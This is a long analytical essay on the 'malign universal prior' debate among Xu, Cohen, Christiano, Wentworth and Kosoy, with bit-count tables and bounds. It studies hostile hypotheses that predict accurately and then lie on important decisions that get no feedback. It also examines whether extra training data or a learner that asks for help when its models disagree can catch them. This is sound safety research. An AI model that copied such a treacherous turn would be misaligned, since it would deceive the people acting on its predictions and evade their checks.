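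Another commenter noticed that the complexity of the Earth counts against both sides, but also thought that the simulators' gain from the anthropic update would shrink to nothing as the data grew longer. That doesn't follow, because more data eliminates hypotheses about other places but doesn't change the odds between the direct hypothesis and simulators who copy the same data correctly.

The megabyte is also hard to reconcile with Hutter's guess that the laws of physics take 160,000 bits. If a pointer of a few hundred bits were enough to locate our data, the direct hypothesis would take about 20 kilobytes, so the data could not have a description length of a megabyte. To reach a megabyte, the pointer would have to specify many chance events, such as which quantum branch we are in. Simulators who imitate our data have to match those events too.

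Xu also estimates two parts of the anthropic update. He guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a machine that suits a given group of simulators, and that perhaps one in a thousand decisions is important.

| Quantity | Bits | Place in the inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators' universe and output rule | 128 (range 80 to 8,000) | $S + R$ |
| Simulators' motives | no figure | $W$ |
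| Ignoring people with unsuitable machines | 20 to 30 | part of $a$ |
| Ignoring unimportant decisions | 10 | part of $a$ |
| Description length of the data | about 8 million | both sides |
| Making the update without agents | no figure | $A$ |

The simulators' quantified advantages total 30 or 40 bits. With a penalty of 128 bits, they have a net disadvantage of 88 to 98 bits, even if every civilization in a suitable universe wanted to influence us. With a penalty of 80 bits, the bottom of Xu's range, the disadvantage is still 40 to 50 bits.

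Xu mentions the places in a universe where nobody is using the prior, but doesn't give a separate figure for the bits saved by ignoring them. That saving depends on the length of the pointer. Suppose that a million places in our universe matter, which is about $2^{20}$. If a pointer to one place takes 300 bits, as Finney guessed for a brain-sized region of space, ignoring the rest saves 280 bits and the simulators are far ahead. If it takes 111 bits, as in Hutter's calculation for finding one person, the saving is 91 bits. Adding Xu's higher figure of 30 bits for the machine brings the total to 121, and the simulators lose by 7 bits before counting any bits for their motives.

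So the count doesn't establish that simulators dominate. Xu calls his argument closer to an existence claim, since one simple universe with interested inhabitants would be enough. But that universe has to be simple enough for its simulators to dominate, so the claim still depends on the numbers. A later reviewer of the post asked how many universes of simulators have programs shorter than a given length, and how many people who rely on the prior live in universes with programs shorter than some other length. These people need universes that allow huge computations, so some of their universes may have the same programs as the simulators' universes. The reviewer thought these two questions were the central ones and found that none of the objections Xu discusses addresses them.

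### Does turning hostile cost extra bits?

Xu answers several objections, and one of his answers is fully convincing. It addresses the objection that a program which predicts correctly for $N$ bits and then turns hostile must be longer than one which keeps predicting correctly. This is true if the switch is hard-coded. But simulators choose to predict well because it gives them influence, and later choose to use it, so the program needs no extra bits for either choice.

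The answer removes one cost and leaves the others. The proportion of simulators who eventually lie is still unknown, and it belongs in $W$.

Xu's answer about how much computing power the simulations require is weaker. Like Christiano, he says that simulators can influence many universes by running a simulation once, and that some universes have far more computing power than others. A commenter replied that civilizations almost always do better to use computing power to pursue their aims directly than to manipulate remote worlds with a low chance of success. Neither side can say what fraction of civilizations would agree with the commenter.

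### Rival simulators

Simulators in different universes presumably want different things. If as many push a decision one way as the other, their efforts might cancel out, and since they can foresee this, they might not try.

This kind of cancellation wouldn't make the prediction accurate, though. Suppose the direct hypothesis gives the next bit a 100 per cent chance of being 1 but has only 1 per cent of the weight, and the rest is split evenly between simulators who favour 0 and simulators who favour 1. The prior then gives each bit a probability of about one half. The reasoner avoids being steered but learns almost nothing about the next bit. Cancellation protects the prediction only if it discourages simulators from taking part.

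Xu doubts that it would discourage them. A universe that is 10 bits simpler than its nearest rival has 1,024 times the weight, so one group might dominate for any given machine. This is possible, but each extra bit of length also allows up to twice as many programs, so many slightly longer universes could together match the weight of the simplest one. Xu adds that groups with different values care about different decisions, so each group has fewer rivals.

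He also considers groups with opposing aims in 100 equally weighted universes. Each group could interfere with a probability of 1 per cent, and would then expect a hundredth of the resources. If one group gives a false bit about a decision while the other 99 imitate the data and predict it accurately, the false bit gets a probability of only about 1 per cent. Xu's answer succeeds if the other 99 instead ignore that decision altogether, because each group can then concentrate on a hundredth of the decisions and give each one 100 times the attention. By chance, about 37 per cent of decisions would then attract no group, another 37 per cent exactly one, and the remaining 26 per cent two or more.

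The simulators might do even better by all pushing for a compromise through acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate each work out what bargain the others would accept and keep to it. Christiano also expected something like this, though he admitted that few people shared his view. This trade requires every party to predict the others well, and there is no evidence either way on whether they could.

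One reader asked how simulators could know which way to influence the output when many people might be reading it. Xu replied that they can study those people by simulating them and, if several are worth influencing, choose among them at random. The simulators don't have to believe they are in a simulation themselves, only that a program could compute their universe.

### Hiding the machine, or not using the prior

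Xu suggests defending against the lexical update by letting some very precise historical data determine the reference machine. Simulators would then need a computationally intensive simulation of our history to learn which machine we had chosen. By his figures, this could deprive them of 20 to 30 bits. The defence fails if some universes can simulate history with little computation, or if simulators in different universes coordinate.

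He also thinks that people elsewhere may reason as we do. If everyone decides that the universal prior is malign and avoids it, nobody gains anything by influencing it. This supports Mikulik's doubt, but when fewer people use the prior, the remaining simulators also have fewer data streams to imitate, so each stream gets more weight. Xu mentions that the symmetry would also break if a civilization with enormous computing power started relying on a close approximation as soon as it discovered the prior.

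### Reading a cell before anyone is there

The objection that Xu calls "inaccessible channels" is that agents inside a program may be unable to control what a simple output rule reads. In the Game of Life, a very simple rule reads one cell from the first step onwards, but the program will have printed a long string before any agents evolve to influence it. Another simple rule reads a cell at every step, perhaps faster than any machine inside the game could change it.

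Xu repeats Christiano's reply to X4vier that our camera didn't exist at the beginning of the universe either, so the direct hypothesis also has to specify when to start reading. A large starting time can have a short description, and a reader of Mikulik's post suggested a rule that waits for an unlikely trigger pattern, which would give the agents as much time as they wanted. If a channel is fast, the agents could finish their calculations first and broadcast the results later. If their physics rules that out, they could use the simplest channel they can control.

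This shows that both sides need bits to specify a starting time, but not that they need the same number, or that the agents could work out which channel to use.

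## 2021: whether simulated beings could control the output that is read

In 2021 Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, went through Christiano's 2016 post almost paragraph by paragraph. He argued that beings inside a program can't know what the program prints, so they can't choose it. If he is right, $R$, the complexity penalty for an output rule that simulators succeed in controlling, is so large that the rest of the count hardly matters. Christiano replied in the comments, and the two eventually agreed, for the most part, on where they disagreed. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) lists Christiano's argument as the "Cartesian Demon Argument", one of six arguments that an AI trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, and argues that all six fail.

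### Life on a work tape

Cohen starts from a Turing machine with three kinds of tape. The input tape supplies random bits, which the machine reads in one direction. The machine can read, write and move in both directions on the work tapes. It can write on the output tape in one direction but cannot read it. Its table of instructions covers all the tapes, but nothing the machine writes on the output tape affects a later step.

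He then treats the universal prior as a mixture of all such machines. He divides a weight of $6/(\pi^2 n^2)$ equally among those with $n$ states, so the ten-state machines together get about 0.6 per cent. Some simple machines will have inhabited universes on their work tapes. The inhabitants can learn every rule that governs the work tapes by doing physics, but the rules for the output tape don't affect anything they can observe. They can't even tell whether a given act prints a 0 or a 1, because for every machine that writes 1 in some situation, an equally probable machine writes 0.

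Christiano expected the inhabitants to put their data wherever a short rule would read it. Cohen replied that the output instructions are independent of the work-tape instructions, so a landmark in the inhabitants' world has no special connection with the output. He thought a simple landmark was the least likely source. The inhabitants' influence matters only if their machine has a lot of weight after the data is observed, and in that case it is probably one of the simplest machines that print the data. Cohen reasoned that if the data came from a simple region, a much simpler machine could have printed it. The inhabitants should therefore expect the output to depend on the most complicated features of their world, which are hard to change and which their neighbors care about.

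This confuses how easy a region is to find with how simple its contents are. If the inhabitants write a camera's data into one cell, a short rule can find the cell, but a machine without inhabitants would not put that data there.

Cohen also thought that a deliberate false prediction would be suicidal. If the inhabitants exist because someone is running their machine to predict a data stream, the output must have matched that stream so far, and a wrong bit would end the run. Even if one inhabitant in a thousand wanted to try it, the other 999 would prefer to go on existing. The best plan Cohen could think of for himself was to live in a way that would teach any watchers what he wanted them to believe about how worlds go, for example that virtue pays. He called this a long shot.

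Christiano replied that nobody runs these machines. People who use the universal prior can only reason about what short programs print, so they imagine the inhabitants and have no simulation to switch off. This answers the suicide objection, but it raises the question of whether anyone has reason to act because of what a stranger imagines about them. Christiano expected many people to disagree with him mainly on this point, and he conceded that the argument fails if no agents reason this way. He thought the argument was most robust when the person using the prior simulates the early history of civilizations to see whether they commit to interfering. In that case, making the commitment has an ordinary causal effect on that person's beliefs.

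### 127 bits of ignorance

Cohen put a number on the inhabitants' ignorance. Take a machine with ten states, two work tapes and an input tape, all using only 0 and 1. It can be in any of ten states while reading any of eight combinations of symbols, so its table has 80 entries. In each, the output instruction is to write 0 and move on, write 1 and move on, or do nothing. Even if the inhabitants know everything else about the table, they face

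$$3^{80} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{38}$$

equally likely sets of output instructions, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. Suppose they pick one at random and act as if it were the true one. If $g(r)$ is their chance of picking the set $r$, the average of $\log_2 g(r)$ over the possible truths is at most $-127$, however intelligent they are. (Christiano had used the same inequality to show that no single predictor beats $q$.)

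Christiano accepted the inequality but denied that it harms the simulators, because they can ignore every output rule they cannot control. In the example with 80 instructions, suppose 78 of the situations occur constantly in the inhabitants' world, while the other two occur only in experiments that the inhabitants can choose to perform. If any of the 78 instructions writes a bit, the machine was printing long before the inhabitants evolved, so they can ignore that case. They care only about tables that write nothing in those 78 situations and write different bits in the other two.

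| Requirement | Bits |
|---|---|
| The machine prints nothing in the 78 common situations | 123.6 |
| The two experiments print different bits | 2.2 |
| The inhabitants guess correctly which one prints 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 126.8 |

The total number of bits hasn't changed, but only one of them now measures ignorance. The rest measure how rare it is for a machine to have an output that its inhabitants can control. They belong in $R$, but intelligence was never expected to remove them.

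The remaining bit doesn't help Cohen much either. He asked whether inhabitants who care only about making the next bit a 1 would have any reason to prefer one action to another. Christiano answered that they want to add a 1 to a particular string. Suppose a camera has recorded 0100 and they want the prior to predict 1, so they try to print 01001. If they mix up the two experiments, the machine prints 10110. This differs from the camera's data at the first bit, so the program drops out of the sum. The mistake never produces 01000, which would support the opposite prediction. The chance of a mix-up halves the simulators' weight, but exchanging 0 and 1 also rules out half of the machines that would otherwise print the camera's data without manipulation, so the odds between the two groups don't change.

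Cohen later withdrew the claim that the inhabitants are completely ignorant. The output has a fairly short description given their world, so if they write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere, that string becomes more likely to appear in the output. He still thought this gave them only very slight and imprecise control.

### A civilization that discovers it is a Turing machine

Christiano thought his original post had been unclear, so he retold the argument from the inside, as a story about our own distant future. He warned that the story was not especially realistic. In it, we discover that all of physics can be described by a Turing machine with 22 states. (By the formula given earlier, writing out the table of one such machine with two symbols takes about 284 bits, far more than the few tens of bits Christiano had suggested in 2016. This affects $S$, the cost of the simulators' universe,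 which was not the main point in dispute.)

We don't find Turing machines deep or natural, but we have simulated vast numbers of other civilizations and know that perhaps one in a million uses something equivalent to define a universal prior. We take this as a hint that we may exist mainly in the imagination of somebody reasoning about such a prior. We decide to act on this with a probability of 1 per cent, which lowers our weight by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits.

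If we do act, we spend a tiny fraction of our resources, still something like a billion billion years of effort, on learning who uses such priors, what they decide and how they connect the prior to their sensors. We also list the output rules we could influence. Most are useless because they have already printed a great deal, but some print nothing until very late, or until something happens that has never occurred naturally.

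Then we write our data wherever one of those rules might read it, without ever finding out whether any attempt has worked. We run experiments at unprecedented energies, arrange star-sized clumps of matter, build enormous numbers of cameras, and make one string the most common pattern in some kind of record.

The weights of the rules add up, so serving a million equally short rules instead of one gains 20 bits. Cohen's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess one rule, doesn't limit how many rules they can serve.

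### The camera faces the same odds

The inhabitants' guesses about the output are almost certainly wrong, but as Christiano pointed out, a randomly chosen output rule almost certainly doesn't read one particular camera on Earth either. In a comparison with the direct hypothesis, only the ratio between the probability that the inhabitants guess correctly and the probability that a random rule reads that camera matters.

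He illustrated this with numbers he admitted were arbitrary. If a fraction $2^{-1000}$ of output rules read the camera and $2^{-600}$ read the highest-energy events in the universe, simulators who control those events have a 400-bit advantage. None of Cohen's $3^{80}$ sets of instructions would print exactly what a camera records, because the machine needs many extra states to find the camera and decode it.

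Christiano also asked Cohen to imagine that physics is the Game of Life. Data on a hard drive is then a pattern of magnetization that is spread over a huge number of cells and moves through the grid, and only someone who knows how the drive works can interpret it. A civilization that understood its physics could, with enough engineering, put the same data into one cell at successive steps. Describing how to read that cell takes far fewer bits than describing how to read the drive.

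He thought the camera had two small advantages. It exists earlier in history, and its world has fewer interesting structures that a rule could pick out instead. As a rough test, he suggested comparing the fraction of the simulators' universe that they devote to influencing priors with the fraction of the camera's universe that its inhabitants devote to cameras. He challenged Cohen to describe a plausible rule for reading a camera that he himself couldn't beat with a shorter rule for reading something the simulators controlled. Cohen didn't offer one.

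On this comparison Christiano has the better argument, even though nobody has counted output rules.

The simulators have a harder problem with starting times, which Xu had discussed. Cohen thought a machine that waits for life before it prints would need cumbersome instructions for recognizing when life has appeared. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth credits the researcher Abram Demski with a similar point, that a pointer to a very late time may take too many bits. If the program uses a definition of intelligent life to determine when to start, a rival program could use the same definition to find the person making the prediction, without any simulators. Christiano's rules triggered by an unprecedented event don't require a definition of intelligence, but they work only if no natural event triggers them first.

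### Is it rational to act on a guess?

Cohen objected that Christiano's simulators don't behave like sensible agents. When they don't know how the output works, they pick a theory at random and act as if it were true. When they care about influencing priors 1 per cent as much as everything else, they randomly choose, 1 per cent of the time, to act as if they cared about nothing else.

Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.9, and another pays 0 or 1 depending on a fact that the player has an even chance of guessing. A rational player takes the 0.9 rather than tossing a coin and, if it lands heads, acting as though the second machine were certain to pay 1. Acting on a randomly chosen theory can work well when the results will show whether the theory was right, but the simulators never see any results.

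Each departure from sensible behavior might take only a few bits to specify. Cohen objected that these departures occur at every step, so including intelligent agents in the program has little benefit. It would be simpler to specify the unusual behavior directly.

He also denied that acting only 1 per cent of the time would make acting more worthwhile. If a \$100 pair of shoes is too expensive for you, buying them with a probability of 1 per cent lowers the average cost to \$1, but you get the shoes only one time in a hundred.

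Christiano replied that influence isn't proportional to weight. For example, simulators with 1,000 times the weight of the direct hypothesis have 99.9 per cent of the total weight. If they halve their chance of acting, they still have 99.8 per cent. The table extends his calculation to a 1 per cent chance of acting, assuming that nothing else has much weight.

| Simulators' weight if they always act, relative to the direct hypothesis | Share if they always act | Share if they act 1 per cent of the time |
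|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 99.9% | 90.9% |
| 10 times | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| Equal | 50% | 1.0% |
| One tenth | 9.1% | 0.1% |

In the top row, the simulators keep nine tenths of their influence with a hundredth of the average burden. In the bottom two rows, they lose almost all of it, as Cohen's shoe buyer does. So the 7-bit penalty is worth accepting only for simulators who already have a large lead.

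The part of Cohen's objection about guessing is weaker. An agent who can't find out which output rule is true can still prefer the action that does best on average over all the rules. Christiano said his simulators would do this, and would toss coins only if that gained them more influence for the resources they used. An agent who wants influence isn't irrational to try for a little of it if trying takes few resources. But it might well decide that so little influence is worthless, and neither Cohen nor Christiano could say how often agents would decide that.

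### A program that makes the update without agents

Christiano had compared the simulators with a program that reads one camera. Cohen's best argument compared them instead with a program that makes the anthropic update without agents, by searching through possible worlds for the data behind important decisions.

Both programs still need the same number of bits to pick out our camera from all the important data. These bits cancel, so the simulators' advantage over an ordinary camera program no longer matters. In the earlier notation, Christiano asked whether $S + R + W$ is less than $a$, while Cohen asks whether it is less than $A$.

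Christiano argued in 2016 that $A$ would be large, because describing a model of computation within itself is awkward. Cohen thought the simulators face the same problem. Advanced agents live only in universes that can support general-purpose computers, so he expected worlds that give rise to simple computations to be at least as common as worlds that give rise to simple life. This is plausible for simple computations in general, but less clear for a search through possible worlds for important decisions. Cohen acknowledged that intuitions could reasonably differ.

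He then estimated every term, which is rare in this debate. He guessed that each estimate had an even chance of ending up within the range he gave if he thought about it for another hour.

| Step | Term | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | $S$ | 18 | 10 to 50 |
| The machine has not yet printed anything | $R$ | 18 | 10 to 30 |
| The agents guess an output they can control | $R$ | 40 | 18 to 150 |
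| They decide to imitate important data | $W$ | 15 | 8 to 35 |
| They decide to make a false prediction | $W$ | 5 | 1 to 12 |
| Total for simulators | $S + R + W$ | 96 | |
| Program without agents | $A$ | 30 | 18 to 100 |

On these figures, the program without agents is 66 bits shorter and has nearly $10^{20}$ times the simulators' weight. But the figures are guesses, and their ranges are wide enough to reverse the result. The low estimates for the simulators add up to 47 bits, less than half the high estimate for the program without agents.

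Christiano questioned both $W$ and $R$. Cohen's 20 bits for $W$ mean that only about one civilization in a million tries to distort a prediction, which Christiano found surprisingly low but not indefensible. (The last 5 bits reflect Cohen's view that 31 out of 32 civilizations that try to influence their output do so only to keep their simulation running. If nobody is running them, as Christiano holds, that motive disappears.)

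For $S$ and $R$, he proposed a different program to compare with Cohen's. It also searches through possible worlds, but it looks for a pattern that simulators could have created so that it would be read, such as the string that occurs most often or the record of the highest-energy experiments. This replaces Cohen's first three rows with a single search. Cohen agreed that it would save a significant number of bits and lowered his estimate for guessing the output from 40 to 25.

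### The number that would decide it

After this exchange the two programs looked very similar. Both run through possible worlds, test what they find and print it. Cohen's program tests whether a data stream matters to someone using the prior, while Christiano's tests whether a pattern looks like a message. Cohen and Christiano agreed that the simulators would control every important prediction if their program is clearly shorter, and hardly any if it is clearly longer.

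Christiano thought it extremely likely that a test for a message would be shorter. Cohen's very preliminary view was that the two tests were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. If the test for a message is shorter by that amount, and Cohen's program, which has no agents, takes 30 bits, then Christiano's takes 15 to 22 bits before counting the simulators' motives. Adding Cohen's figure of 20 bits for motives brings it to 35 to 42 bits, so Cohen's program is shorter by 5 to 12 bits. If motives take only 5 bits, Christiano's program takes 20 to 27 bits and is shorter by 3 to 10.

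The simulators therefore win only if the difference in length between the two searches exceeds $W$. Neither Cohen nor Christiano wrote out either program for a particular reference machine. Doing so would give an upper limit on each length, though a shorter version of either might still exist.

Christiano's search seems likely to be the shorter one, because "find the most common string" includes nothing about decisions, predictions or the prior. But Cohen pointed out that it must also choose between competing messages and turn a physical pattern into bits. The simulators must also have actually made the pattern, not just been able to. If nobody in a world has tried to send anything, the most common string is whatever nature happens to repeat, and a program that prints it will soon fail to match the camera's data.

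## 2021 to 2022: whether more data removes the hostile hypotheses

A program that prints a single wrong bit is permanently eliminated from the universal prior. This suggests a simple way to remove simulators, which is to collect a great deal of data before relying on any prediction. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued along these lines in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, written when LessWrong's users looked back on the posts of 2020.

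### The guarantee and its exceptions

Xu had conceded that simulators who distort the prior can't predict well in every possible world. Wentworth replied that the theorems are much stronger. As the data grows, no computable method predicts better than the universal prior in *any* computable world. So simulators gain nothing by specializing in worlds where they have short descriptions. Whenever they distort a prediction, they do worse than the direct hypothesis, and with enough data they lose all their weight. On this view, training the predictor on enough data before using it solves the problem, though nobody can compute how much is enough.

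Rathmanner and Hutter describe how fast the universal prior's predictions improve. If the source is deterministic, the prior gives the wrong bit a probability below $1/t$ at all but a vanishing fraction of steps $t$. After a million bits, that probability is almost always below one in a million. But simulators would choose which steps are the exceptions according to their own interests.

Wentworth noted his own exception to the theorems, which assume that a program computes the world. No program computes the universal prior, so the theorems don't cover a world that contains a second copy of the predictor or reacts to its output. AIXI faces such a world because its future data depend on its actions. So does a forecaster whose published forecasts come true because people believe them. In the worst case, someone runs a copy of the predictor to learn the original's prediction and then makes the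 opposite happen, much as in Putnam's argument.

Wentworth concluded that the prior is malign only in certain surroundings. A January 2021 post, *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, had instead classed the malign prior as an "inner alignment" problem, in which the stated goal (accurate prediction) is harmless but the learning process favors hypotheses with aims of their own. Wentworth thought this classification treated the problem as too separate from the predictor's surroundings. He expected the problem to disappear once researchers had a good theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict.

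Christiano answered that he couldn't see how such a theory would help. The same problem seems to return if we replace the universal prior with a reflective oracle, which lets predictors reason about worlds containing predictors like themselves. A creature that only estimates features of the universal prior by mathematical reasoning is also vulnerable, even though its universe may be computable. Simulators can therefore do damage without Wentworth's exceptions, in a world where every assumption of the theorem holds.

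### Why earlier data leave the odds unchanged

Take a hostile hypothesis $h$ that copies the reasoner's data until it makes a false prediction, and the direct hypothesis $d$. Let $w_h$ and $w_d$ be their weights before any data, and $h(x)$ and $d(x)$ the probabilities they give to the data $x$. After $x$, the odds between them are

$$\frac{w_h\,h(x)}{w_d\,d(x)}.$$

Until the distortion, $h(x)$ equals $d(x)$, so the two cancel and the odds stay at $w_h/w_d$ no matter how long $x$ is. The table shows the effect using invented weights, with the simulators starting at 1,000 times the weight of the direct hypothesis.

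| | Direct hypothesis | Simulators | All other programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any data | 1 in $10^{15}$ | 1 in $10^{12}$ | nearly everything |
| After a million bits | 0.1% | 99.9% | almost nothing |
| After a billion bits | 0.1% | 99.9% | almost nothing |
| After one false prediction | nearly 100% | 0 | almost nothing |

The first million bits do a great deal of work, but all of it is against other programs. The next 999 million achieve nothing.

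More data does help against simulators who copy badly. If their imitation is slightly off and adds 0.001 bits of loss per observation, they lose a 20-bit lead after 20,000 observations. Wentworth's advice is sound against these simulators, and the accurate ones must also keep up their simulation for longer when the record is long.

### How many errors the loss bound permits

The loss bound derived earlier limits the predictor's total excess loss to the description length of the true source. A confident false prediction that gives the true outcome a probability of one in a thousand adds $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, of loss. If the source takes a million bits to describe, the bound alone therefore allows about 100,000 such errors. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* proves a similar bound for data with more than two symbols.

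Simulators are unlikely to cause anywhere near the maximum of 100,000 confident errors, because the same million bits also have to cover everything else the predictor gets wrong while it learns. At any moment, the remaining excess loss is at most $\log_2(1/s)$, where $s$ is the direct hypothesis's current share of the weight. If training has eliminated everything except the direct hypothesis and simulators who lead it by 100 bits, $s$ is about $2^{-100}$. The predictor has then used about 999,900 of its million bits, and the remaining 100 allow ten confident errors. If the simulators lead by 10 bits, the remaining bits allow one.

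So Wentworth is right that simulators cannot keep influence for long, and they can use it far fewer times than the crude calculation suggests. But one error may be enough if it concerns a decision with consequences large enough for simulators to want to influence it.

These limits also apply only to the exact universal prior. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) extends the theory to approximations. Let $\eta$ be the approximation's average extra loss, in bits, on sequences drawn from the exact prior, and let $w$ be the true source's prior weight. The approximation's total squared error on that source is then at most

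$$\frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

The new term $\eta/w$ is needed because an average can hide a disaster in one improbable world. For a source with weight $2^{-20}$, the bound is about 22 if $\eta$ is 0, but about 11,500 if $\eta$ is 0.01 bits. For a source that takes a million bits to describe, the approximation would have to be almost perfect for the bound to be informative.

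### What kind of feedback would be enough

Christiano's main reply to Wentworth assumes only that some important decisions get no feedback and that the simulators can recognize them. The simulators can then distort their predictions for those decisions and predict accurately everywhere else. He agreed that a malign prior would not matter if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe. In Taylor's example of the sealed room, people would not have time to recover.

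Wentworth liked this framing and thought it came closer to the core problem than his own explanation. But he understood feedback more broadly, and what mattered to him was whether anyone can tell which answer is *correct*. If people can do this for every kind of question that an agent in the prior might single out, they can build a training set that covers all those kinds and eliminate the simulators before the predictor has any power. Catastrophes are then irrelevant, because all the mistakes happen in training.

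Christiano pointed out that people need to find the questions on which the system would go wrong, as well as know the right answer to each question. They can look for these questions in advance through adversarial training (searching for inputs that make a system misbehave), or wait for errors in use and correct them. If the search fails and an error is catastrophic, the first error is fatal. More realistically, he wrote, many systems would encounter such inputs at the same time, causing a first wave of failures.

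Christiano's addition seems to me decisive in the case of simulators in particular, because training on known answers eliminates only simulators who wrongly think people will act on the prediction. Suppose somebody trains the predictor on last year's sealed-room report, which is now known. Nobody will act on that prediction, so simulators who understand the situation lose nothing by getting it right. They care about questions where people will act on the prediction before anyone can check it, and no training set can contain those answers in time.

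### Asking for help when the leading hypotheses disagree

Even if correction would come too late, a learner might detect beforehand that its hypotheses disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) builds a learner on this idea. It imitates a person, called the demonstrator, and can hand any decision back to them. The environment never resets, so a mistake may be permanent.

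The learner starts with a countable set of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights only on actions that the demonstrator chose. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by current weight and keeps the leading ones. A model qualifies if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
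2. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any leading model gives to that action, and performs the action with that probability.
3. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

In this invented example, two models lead.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| True model of the demonstrator | 0.9 | 0.1 |
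| Hostile model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Learner acts by itself | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The learner asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.7, and the demonstrator sometimes chooses B. Including those cases, the total probability of B is 0.17. It would be 0.1 without the hostile model and 0.8 if the learner trusted the hostile model. If the true model gave A a probability of 1 and the hostile model gave B a probability of 1, both minimums would be 0 and the learner would always ask. The demonstrator would then choose A, which would eliminate the hostile model without harm.

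All this protection depends on the true model being among the leaders. Cohen and colleagues prove that it stays there for ever with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{w},$$

where $w$ is now the true model's prior weight. Setting $\alpha$ to a thousandth of $w$ gives 99.9 per cent. They also prove that the learner asks less and less often, that its own choices converge to the demonstrator's, and that an event sufficiently improbable under the demonstrator remains improbable under the learner.

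They tested the method on a toy problem. A travel agent sends restaurant preferences for three clients, who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes, and the learner has to take over from her. The learner had 531,441 models to choose from and an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients want a recommendation at about three steps in eight, so the travel agent had to handle only about 4 per cent of the requests.

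The theorems assume that the true model is one of those the learner considers. This assumption is easier to satisfy for imitation than for prediction in general. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the paper, Cohen notes that the learner can be bigger than the person it models and never has to model itself, which also avoids Wentworth's exceptions. The paper still concedes that no computational model will match a real demonstrator exactly, and it leaves approximate models to later work.

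### When the truth has too little weight

The harder requirement is that $\alpha$ be smaller than $w$, because nobody knows the value of $w$. Suppose one hostile model has 1,000 times the weight of the true one. With an $\alpha$ of 0.01, the true model doesn't qualify as a leader, so the learner sees no disagreement and acts on the false prediction without asking. An $\alpha$ of 0.0001 would admit the true model, but also many more hostile models, each of which can raise false alarms.

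The paper's limit on these requests is

$$\text{expected sum of } \theta_t^3 \;\le\; |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Because $\alpha$ has to be below $w$, the right-hand side grows at least as fast as $1/w^4$, which Cohen and colleagues call a weakness of their approach. It is also extremely loose. For the travel agent, if all models start with equal weights, it comes to about $2 \times 10^{50}$, although the learner asked fewer than 500 times in a typical run.

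But some growth is unavoidable, as Christiano showed in the comments on Cohen's post. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted models, one of them correct, and 1,000 dangerous decisions. On each decision, a different model disagrees with all the others. In 999 cases, the model that disagrees is wrong. In the remaining case, it is the correct model, and following the other 999 would cause a catastrophe. The learner can't tell which case it is in, so it has to query all 1,000 times, or $1/w$. Christiano thought $w$ for a model of a real person was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

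Cohen agreed with the example but found it preposterous as a description of real data. If the first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the wrong models that outweigh the truth would fail to predict it, and the next observation would remove many of the rest. As long as that continues, the number of requests grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$. To use this, the paper suggests having the demonstrator make all the early decisions and treating the resulting weights as a new prior. But this can't raise the truth's share of the weight very far if hostile models copy the demonstrator perfectly, because early data don't change the odds between those models and the truth.

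The ratio of hostile to true weight therefore determines whether asking for help is practical. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, showed this with a simpler rule for predicting bits from a deterministic person. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on the total weight of hostile hypotheses and $\delta$ a lower limit on the weight of the true one. The predictor discards every hypothesis with weight below $\delta$. It predicts a bit only if the remaining hypotheses all agree on it, or if those in favor outweigh those against by more than $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, it asks for help. Hostile hypotheses can't change such a prediction, because the chosen bit would still have more weight without their support.

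At first, each request eliminates about half of the surviving weight, so it takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ requests to get down to $\varepsilon$. After that, each request eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight $\delta$ or more, so the second stage takes up to about $\varepsilon/\delta$ requests. If $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-20}$ and $\delta$ is $2^{-30}$, the total is roughly 20 + 1,000 requests, which a person could answer. If hostile hypotheses led by 100 bits, the second stage would take up to about $10^{30}$.

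Christiano accepted Kosoy's count and expected about $(\varepsilon/\delta)^2$ requests when the person acts partly at random. He gave significant probability to a ratio of $2^{100}$ or more. He also worried that efficient learning algorithms would run only one hypothesis most of the time, in which case checking for disagreement could multiply the computation needed by the same ratio. Another of his concerns was that many AI systems might stop to ask at once.

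Cohen's best guess was that hostile models are longer than the true one, since they must work out what the person will do and also decide when to lie. Christiano replied that part of a program isn't always shorter than the whole, because a short program can write a longer one and run it. This repeats their disagreement over the program without agents, and the same numbers are missing.

Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when hostile models would act. One request eliminates a hostile model whatever its weight, so a large ratio leads to many requests only if many models turn hostile at different moments. Cohen saw no reason for them to spread out, because doing so would exhaust the demonstrator's patience for the benefit of whichever model came last, and the most important moments would attract many at once. Christiano answered that if a moment that attracts many models is sure to trigger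 a request, a competent model will choose one that attracts fewer. This is a fair point, but a model that lies alone also triggers a request, as long as the true model is still among the highest-weighted models.

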